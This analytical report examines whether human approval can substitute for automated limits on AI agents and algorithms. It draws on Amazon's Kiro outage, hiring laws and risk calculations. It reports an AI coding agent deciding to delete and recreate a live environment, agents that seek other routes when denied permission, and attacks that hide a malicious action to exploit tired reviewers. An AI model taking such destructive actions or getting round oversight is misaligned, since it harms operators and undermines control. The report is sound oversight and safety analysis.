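In December 2025, a service for tracking cloud spending failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, after an engineer used Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of which also involved an AI tool. Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed. Amazon responded partly with more human review, which raises the question of whether this review replaced automated limits or supplemented them.

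### The Kiro disruption

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* (FT) reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. The FT relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire.

Amazon confirmed an outage to Reuters but disputed the FT's account of the cause. In its public statement, Amazon said that a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, had failed in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling AI's involvement "a coincidence".

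TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. That detail therefore depends on the FT's anonymous sources. The FT reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this one had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the disruption had happened elsewhere in the company.

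The two explanations of the December failure are compatible. Kiro may have chosen to delete the system, but it could do so only because the engineer's permissions allowed it. Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company can narrow permissions but cannot be sure what an agent will choose to do. But "coincidence" is too strong a word for the AI tool's involvement, since an engineer with the same excessive permissions might never have thought of deleting the system. AWS itself advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and warns that agents work so fast that the damage from a mistaken permission grows quickly.

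### The approvals before the disruption

Kiro's own approval prompt was one of two kinds of approval that could have prevented the disruption. Amazon told the FT that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Kiro's documentation is less absolute. According to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the agent's default mode lets it change files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". Commands that Kiro does not recognize still need approval, but if a user chooses "Run and Trust", similar commands then run automatically. The product may have changed since December. Amazon's statement does not mention whether Kiro asked the engineer before it acted, and one of the FT's sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening.

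Even if a prompt appeared, the engineer answering it would have been the one who gave Kiro the task. Likewise, the Citigroup trader who approved the mistaken order had also entered it.

According to the FT's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers normally also needed a colleague's approval before making such changes, but not in the two cases it described. Employees told the FT that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. If an engineer had too much access, the agent would therefore have had it too.

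Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review. People at other companies skip checks too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust such code to work. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code.

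Amazon described the broad permissions as a mistake, which implies that nobody had decided to rely on Kiro's practice of asking before it acts. The disruption would be a case of control substitution if Amazon had granted the permissions because of that practice. Amazon has also not publicly explained why the engineer did not need a colleague's approval.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest, on March 5, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, viewing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders as a result, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

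Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on March 10. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference beforehand. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw the original wording.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have".

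The deleted line does not prove that Amazon's public account is false, because a draft can be wrong and the document covered more than one week in March. But even on Amazon's account, an automated safeguard was missing or too weak, since nothing contained the mistake. An engineer was already between the AI tool and the website, and accepted the tool's advice. An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because the engineer believed the advice was right. A colleague might have caught the error, but not by checking the advice against the same outdated wiki.

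### The disputed sign-offs

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's stores, wrote to staff about the outages. The Financial Times reported that his plan would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon denied this, telling Fortune that these engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval. Its public statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

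Amazon also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider's report on internal documents. Before deploying a change to one of these systems, engineers had to document it and get two reviews.

The reset and Amazon's denial can both be accurate, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system includes changes made with AI without being specific to engineers who use AI. The evidence for the reset's two reviews is therefore stronger than the evidence for senior sign-off, which Amazon disputes.

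| Safeguard | Before the event | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **AWS, December 2025** | | |
| Kiro's request for authorization | On by default, according to Amazon | Amazon announced no change |
| Engineer's permissions | Broader than Amazon expected | Amazon named no specific change |
| Second person's approval | Usual, but not needed in this case, according to the FT | Mandatory peer review for production access |
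| Automated checks | Unclear | Possibly among "numerous safeguards" that Amazon did not name |
| **Retail site, March 2026** | | |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | No known requirement | Reported by the FT, denied by Amazon |
| Review of changes to critical systems | Unclear | Two reviews and documentation for 90 days, according to NDTV |
| Automated checks | Failed to contain one engineer's mistake | Treadwell planned more |

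### Did review replace tighter limits?

Amazon's statement about the December disruption is weak evidence that human review replaced automated safeguards. The company blamed excessive permissions, and the only remedy it named was peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems. But it described peer review as one of several safeguards, and it presumably also corrected the misconfigured role it had identified. The statement doesn't establish whether Amazon tightened permissions more generally.

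Peer review for production access may itself restrict permissions. If the software blocks an engineer from a live system until a colleague agrees, it also blocks the engineer's agent. The colleague can waive this restriction, but it is stronger than asking the engineer to approve the agent's next command. Amazon has not explained whether the colleague reviews the request for access, the change itself or both.

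The evidence about the retail outages is better. The HR Digest quotes Treadwell as writing that Amazon would introduce temporary practices to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. "In parallel", it would invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". Deterministic safeguards apply fixed rules, while agentic ones presumably use AI to check changes. Treadwell therefore planned to add human review and automated limits at the same time.

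Amazon's response counts against the claim that review displaces other safeguards. Amazon could ask for a second review immediately, but new software would take time to write and test, so it made sense to use reviewers in the meantime. Some nuclear plant owners, by contrast, relied on operators as a permanent replacement for fire barriers.

The memo shows that Amazon planned safeguards, but not that it finished them. Amazon could still have postponed the automated ones if the temporary reviews seemed to be going well. It was also responding to a highly visible failure, which gives managers strong reasons to add every protection they can. A team designing a new agent without that pressure might behave differently.

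The agentic safeguards may not be firm limits either. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget after the Kiro disruption that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". He wanted companies to use conventional tests as well as AI-based ones.

### Brandwine's case against repeated approvals

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that human review of agents "isn't necessarily the gold standard". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, Brandwine draws on the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. For example, an emergency room nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms becomes less disciplined and eventually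 misses a real emergency.

Brandwine expects the same of people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions. He says they start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The nurse example is only an illustration, but Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Under Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end", the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show whether a person or an agent acting on their behalf took an action. An agent with its own identity can also have narrower permissions than the person using it, whereas employees told the FT that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer.

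By June, Amazon was using automated limits as well as human reviewers. Fixed rules prohibited destructive actions, each agent had a maximum set of permissions, and the system generated narrower rules for each task. A fixed rule against destructive actions could have stopped the deletion the FT described. It is unclear when Amazon introduced these limits, so they may not have been a response to the outages.

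Accountability is a weaker safeguard than these limits because it takes effect mainly after something has gone wrong. It may make people think harder about what access they give an agent, but it can also get them blamed for faults they could not have prevented. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers in this way after both sets of outages. Amazon did call both failures user error, although it also said its own systems had let the retail mistake spread.

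Brandwine also described a problem that resembles the FT's account of Kiro. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it, even when no attacker has misled it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission does not help, because it looks for another way to do it. Brandwine said Amazon got much better results by explaining that the action would disrupt a live system. An agent can still ignore an explanation, so a company would also want a limit that covers every way of deleting the database.

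### Amazon's own sign-offs

Amazon's peer reviews do not necessarily contradict Brandwine's warning, which was about people who approve one agent action after another. A peer reviewer may see a whole change or an access request far less often. The reset's extra reviews also covered only critical systems for 90 days. If scrutiny declines with repetition, it makes sense to reserve approvals for a few important decisions.

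Whether Amazon can keep the number small is less certain. Quinn argues that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, by Roytburg's count. Most of the people cut in October were middle managers, who may not have reviewed much code. But if the remaining engineers produce more changes with AI, each will also have more to review, and peer review could become the kind of repetitive approval that Brandwine criticized.

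AWS gives its customers similar advice about code written by agents. Agents can write code faster than people can review it, so AWS recommends automated checks for problems that a fixed rule can detect, such as passwords stored in code or overly broad permissions. These checks are meant to leave fewer and less serious problems for human reviewers. A check for overly broad permissions might have caught the December mistake before anyone ran Kiro, depending on how Amazon had set up the engineer's role.

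## Laws that lift duties when a person is involved

Amazon decided for itself how far to rely on reviewers. A legislature or regulator can influence that choice for thousands of companies at once by imposing duties on automated decisions and lifting those duties when a person takes part. Companies then have a legal reason to add a reviewer, even one who catches very few errors.

The duties these laws lift are mostly audits, notices and rights of appeal. None is a hard limit, but a company that drops one because it has added a reviewer is still using control substitution. The link between the reviewer and the missing duty is in the text of the law, though it is much harder to establish why a particular company added its reviewer.

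Suppose an employer with offices in New York City, California and Germany uses software bought from a vendor to score and rank a thousand applicants for a job. At first, the software invites the top 50 to an interview and rejects the rest without human review. The employer then adds a recruiter, who sees the applications with their scores and can overrule the ranking. Four laws treat this change differently.

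### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer relying on a contract or consent must still let a rejected applicant give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. It must also tell applicants about the logic the software uses.

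If the recruiter really makes the decisions, Article 22 no longer applies and the employer can drop all of this. Other parts of the GDPR still apply. For example, the employer may have to assess the risks to applicants in advance, because that duty covers extensive automated evaluation even when a person makes the final decision.

The recruiter has to consider every applicant, though. If the recruiter reads only the top 100 applications, the software alone has rejected the other 900, and Article 22 still protects those applicants. The EU's Court of Justice also made the exemption harder to use in 2023, in a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By that reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to an employer whose recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, although in the court's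 case the agency and the lender were separate companies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to allow solely automated decisions under set conditions. According to a recital reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the European Parliament had not agreed its own, so none of the proposed GDPR changes was law.

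The Commission's version would have given companies less reason to add a token reviewer, since they could have automated more decisions openly. But more applicants would have had no person involved in their cases unless they asked for one afterwards.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include filtering and evaluating job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

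- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts résumés into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption. The ranking tool almost certainly would not, even with a recruiter involved, because the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating how well people are likely to perform at work. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to risk management, technical records and accuracy tests, so the recruiter's review would not replace those other safeguards.

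Vendors decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. A vendor that decides its system is exempt must document its reasoning before selling the system and show that documentation to regulators on request. The 2024 text also required the vendor to register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley lists this registration duty among the topics of the Act's 2026 amendments.

Those amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). They moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The German office therefore has to comply with Article 22 now but has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

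### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

An independent auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each race and gender group, then divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 20% of men and 14% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 lets employers use a tool with a poor ratio but requires them to publish the ratio.

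The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Even when a recruiter can overrule the ranking, the employer therefore needs an audit if the score counts for more than any other factor. The employer can drop the audit, its publication and the notices if the recruiter treats the score as one of several equally important factors. Few recruiters could say precisely how much weight they gave the score, so employers have considerable freedom to conclude that they are exempt.

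Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and nobody has to approve the decision first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion", which is a little strong, since the city can investigate and fine an employer that decides wrongly.

### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

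Wright and colleagues caution against reading these numbers as evidence of widespread lawbreaking. An employer that has published no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools were fair by this measure, or, as they suggest, employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them. The study does not show how many of the other 373 employers were relying on a recruiter's involvement, so it is evidence that the definition makes substitution hard to detect, not that substitution is common.

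### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency approved rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the main duties. These include telling people before using the technology on them, letting them opt out in some cases, and explaining afterwards how it was used. Businesses also have to assess the risks.

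Earlier drafts of California's ADMT regulations covered more software. Some commenters complained the definition could include spreadsheets and tools that merely assist a person, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement".

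Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyze it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets all three conditions for every applicant, the tool falls outside the definition.

Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, told readers that an organization could use these technologies without triggering the definition and "thus avoid the burdensome compliance activities". This is ordinary legal advice, and it shows that businesses have an incentive to stay outside the definition. It does not show how many have done so, or whether their reviewers do the job well.

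Human review after a decision can also lift a duty. A business whose tool does fall under the rules can generally refuse to let people opt out if it lets them appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Here, at least, the applicant can start the review and has a strong interest in pointing out mistakes.

Since October 2025, California's separate civil rights rules on hiring have covered both software that makes employment decisions alone and software that helps a person make them. An employer therefore remains responsible for a discriminatory tool even when a person makes the final choice.

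### What the employer can drop

| Law | Does adding the recruiter lift duties? | What may fall away |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the recruiter genuinely decides each case | Limits on automating the decision, the right to contest it, information about the tool's logic |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | No, because the tool profiles applicants | Nothing, though the duties start only in December 2027 |
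| New York City, Local Law 144 | Only if the score counts for no more than some other factor | Yearly bias audit, published results, notices to candidates |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Notice before use, opt-out or appeal, explanation of how the tool was used, and possibly the risk assessment |

A recruiter who carefully reads every application may replace some of these safeguards quite well, for example by correcting a mistake that a rejected applicant would otherwise have had to appeal.

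The bias audit is different because it catches a pattern that recruiters can't see when they review one applicant and one score at a time. A woman with a score of 62 may look like a slightly weaker candidate, and only a comparison of hundreds of results would show that the tool gives women lower scores in general. Even a recruiter who never gets tired could miss this, so an exemption from the audit removes a check that human review does not provide. An employer could keep both, since an auditor needs only the records and none of the recruiter's time.

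### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

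The collection is not a random sample. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare, which Green chose because they were controversial. The collection is therefore better evidence of how policymakers justify oversight than of how often they do.

Green's first criticism is that people are bad at overseeing automated systems. Officials often accept automated advice that is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When officials overrule software, they often make the outcome worse. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where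 child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

The second criticism is that oversight rules legitimize flawed tools. If officials believe a person will catch the mistakes, they have less reason to ask whether the tool is good enough to use. Green calls this a loophole, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and leave its front-line staff to take the blame.

The best documented example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required written warnings with each score because it was worried about errors and bias, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that if the tool was too unreliable to use without a judge, there was little evidence that adding one made it acceptable. The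 court gave the judge's involvement as part of its reason for allowing the tool, which is much firmer evidence than anything in the New York study.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the shift in blame. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

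Green's argument shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend algorithms, but it can't show that they would have rejected those algorithms without that oversight. Some legislatures might have passed no restriction at all without an exemption for human review.

### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. He does not want to remove people from these decisions.

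In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision and whether people can oversee it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An agency should leave a decision entirely to people if it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

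That research would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then move to the officials who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring those officials after adopting the tool. It should assume that oversight will fail until it has evidence that oversight works. Similarly, the US nuclear regulator expects crews to demonstrate an action before a plant relies on them to perform it.

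In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

A private employer choosing a hiring tool could run the first stage's tests, though a public vote would make little sense there. The tests would cost money, and recruiters might be more careful in a laboratory than on their 300th application of the week, so monitoring would matter as much as the initial result. Good results would not justify every tool. Green argues that some would be unjust even if people caught every error, and that effective oversight would make them harder to oppose.

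### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

Regulators have answered part of this criticism by trying to exclude token reviewers. In 2018 a body of EU privacy regulators advised that oversight under Article 22 must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's privacy regulator added in 2020 that Article 22 still applies to a decision that somebody has merely "rubber-stamped".

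Newer laws give these ideas more legal force. California has turned them into three binding conditions. The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025 so that a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The EU AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Green complained in 2022 that none of the policies he had surveyed defined meaningful oversight precisely. California's test is an improvement, and a recruiter who approved the whole ranking with one click would fail it. However, the test covers only what the reviewer knows, does and may decide, so a recruiter could meet all three conditions and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

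### Can anyone verify the review?

Authority is the easiest part to check. An investigator can read the recruiter's job description, see whether the software lets the recruiter change a result, and ask whether managers have ever punished anyone for doing so. Competence is harder to check, but the employer can keep training records and test whether recruiters understand what a score means.

Actual review is the most difficult to verify. Software can record how long an application stayed open, which can expose a recruiter who decides in two seconds but can't confirm that one who takes two minutes is paying attention. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them uncovered almost all of each board and still missed more defects.

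Another possible measure is how often the recruiter disagrees with the tool. Green notes that some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often. But suppose the tool is wrong about 2% of applicants. A perfect recruiter would overrule it 2% of the time, but so would a careless one who changed 2% of the results at random. If regulators set a minimum rate, recruiters could meet it by overruling correct decisions.

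A better test would be for the employer to insert invented applications with clearly wrong scores, without telling the recruiter which ones, and count how many the recruiter corrects. Anthropic did something similar when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' sessions. Hiring is less clear-cut, because two good recruiters may disagree about a candidate, so the planted errors would have to be obvious, such as a licensed nurse whom the tool scored as unlicensed. Neither California's definition nor the EU guidance on Article 22 requires such a test.

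Even a good test is of little use to outsiders who don't know that a company has claimed an exemption. California's exemption removes the duty to notify applicants, so an applicant who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer has a diligent recruiter, has a careless one or doesn't use a ranking tool. The EU AI Act handles this better by making a vendor write down why its system is exempt. New York and California could require an employer that relies on a recruiter for its exemption to file a short statement that names the tool, describes what the recruiter does and reports any test of the recruiter's work. This would cost much less than a full audit and would give an investigator a claim to check.

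## Calculating whether a reviewer can replace a limit

After measuring a reviewer's catch rate, somebody has to decide whether it is high enough to drop another safeguard. For a payment cap, a few multiplications give a first answer, but it is harder to find numbers that will still be accurate once the cap is gone.

### Ten harmful payments a year

Suppose a company's payment agent attempts ten harmful payments a year, mostly to settle forged invoices. The cap misses the 5% that fall below it. A manager who reviews every payment catches half of the harmful ones. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently.

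| Safeguards | Calculation | Harmful payments made per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 10 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cap and manager | 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Manager alone | 10 × 0.5 | 5 |

If the company has both safeguards and removes the cap, it makes 20 times as many harmful payments. A better manager would not change that factor. With a manager who catches 90%, the number of harmful payments rises from 0.05 to 1. The manager's miss rate appears in both figures and cancels out, so the factor is one divided by the cap's miss rate.

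The manager alone matches the cap alone only at a catch rate of 95%. A company that has both would still be worse off at that rate if it removed the cap, because the manager would have to catch 97.5% to keep the total at 0.25 a year.

### Expected loss and the largest possible loss

These counts ignore the size of each payment. Suppose the harmful payments that fit under the cap average $4,000 and the others average $60,000. The company then loses an average of $2,000 a year with the cap alone and $286,000 with the manager alone.

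A manager with a 95% catch rate would let through as few forged payments as the cap does, but the company would lose about $28,600 a year because the manager would miss large payments as often as small ones. Real managers probably check large invoices more carefully. If the manager caught 99% of the large forgeries and half of the small ones, the average loss would be $6,700, still more than three times the loss with the cap alone.

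A manager who was equally likely to catch any harmful invoice would have to catch about 99.65% of them to bring the average down to $2,000. The company would then make a large harmful payment about once every 30 years. But the average doesn't show the largest possible loss, which is $10,000 a day with the cap and the whole account without it.

The cap also doesn't stop losses from adding up over time. An attacker who sends forged invoices totaling $10,000 every working day could take $200,000 in a month, so the company still needs someone to check the accounts afterwards.

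### A reviewer whose attention runs out

The manager's catch rate may also fall as the number of payments grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%. Turan assumed this pattern rather than measuring it in people.

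Suppose that the manager fits the model and can review 25 payments a day before tiring, and that a harmful payment is equally likely to come up at any point in the day. The agent still attempts ten harmful payments a year.

| Payments reviewed per day | Average catch rate | Harmful payments per year, manager alone | Harmful payments per year, cap and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
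| 50 | 87% | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 56% | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 38% | 6.2 | 0.31 |

Up to about 38 payments a day, the manager alone does as well as the cap alone, with 0.5 harmful payments a year. A small company could therefore have good reason to replace the cap with a manager, but find that the reason no longer holds a few years later as its payment volume grows. The model also overstates how well the manager performs, since real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

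Turan used the model to find what share of a coding agent's actions a person should review. An AI model scored the risk of 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions.

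This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so it cannot show that real reviewers behave this way. But if approval fatigue does occur, adding more prompts does not always make a system safer.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer gave the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent only 26% kept the chance at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

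Turan's system can only let an action run or ask a person about it. With a hard limit, it could also refuse the action without asking, which would use none of the reviewer's attention.

### Commands that both safeguards missed

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to check the assumption of independence, because it recorded how a person and auto mode each judged the same dangerous commands. The counts that Anthropic published are enough to fill in the whole table:

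| | Tester caught it | Tester missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or 5.2%. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. The most likely explanation is that some commands appeared harmless, so both the testers and auto mode missed them.

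Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that 100 dangerous commands would get past both safeguards, and 110 did. The error is small because the testers caught so few commands overall. It matters more to a designer estimating how much a reviewer adds. The testers' overall catch rate suggests that a person would stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode lets through, more than two and a half times the actual share.

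In the same table, removing the testers raises the number of missed commands from 110 to 116, while removing auto mode raises it from 110 to 910, or about eight times as many. If the safeguards had been independent, removing auto mode would have led to about nine times as many missed commands. Shared weaknesses therefore make removing a limit slightly less damaging than the simple formula predicts, but only because the two safeguards together already missed more commands than the formula predicts.

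In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the simple formula to argue that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, only 6% will get past both. Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but the 6% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the researcher noticed only 60% of the hazards that the assistant missed, 12% of all hazards would get past both.

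### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants do this kind of calculation with a standard method called layer of protection analysis. For each possible accident, they estimate how often something happens that could cause it, then multiply by each safeguard's miss rate, the chance that it fails when needed. If the resulting accident rate is higher than the company will accept, they add or improve a safeguard.

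*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a report by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, gives the example of a weekly task in which an operator makes an error once in 100 attempts, or 0.52 times a year. Suppose the error is failing to stop pumping fuel into a tank. If a second operator fails to respond to a high-level alarm one time in ten, the tank overflows about once in 19 years. Adding an automatic shutoff that also fails one time in ten would reduce this to about once in 190 years.

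Analysts may multiply by a safeguard's miss rate only if the safeguard passes three tests. It must be effective, meaning it can detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time without help from another layer. An alarm alone fails this test because somebody has to respond to it. The safeguard must also be independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the accident. And it must be auditable, so that the company can keep checking that it works.

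In the simplest form of the analysis, the independence test gives an operator no credit for responding to an alarm if that operator's mistake started the accident. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain that whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Citigroup's trader, who entered the wrong order and then dismissed the warnings about it, would have received no credit as a safeguard.

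A second person will not necessarily catch the first person's error. The Process Safety Leadership Group tells analysts to ask why a checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If an operator opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague will confirm that it is open without noticing that it is the wrong one. A manager who compares an invoice only with the agent's summary has the same problem. The group advises analysts to claim no benefit from a check if they doubt that it would work.

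### The limit on credit for a human response

Even when an operator's response to an alarm passes all three tests, analysts normally assume that it fails at least one time in ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lets a company claim that such a response cuts risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, the company must show that the alarm, the operator and the equipment together meet the full standard for automatic safety systems.

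By this convention, the best manager would catch 90% of the harmful payments. One a year would still go out, compared with 0.5 a year under the cap alone. An approval prompt probably deserves less credit than an alarm, because a well-managed alarm is rare and means that something is wrong, whereas most prompts are routine.

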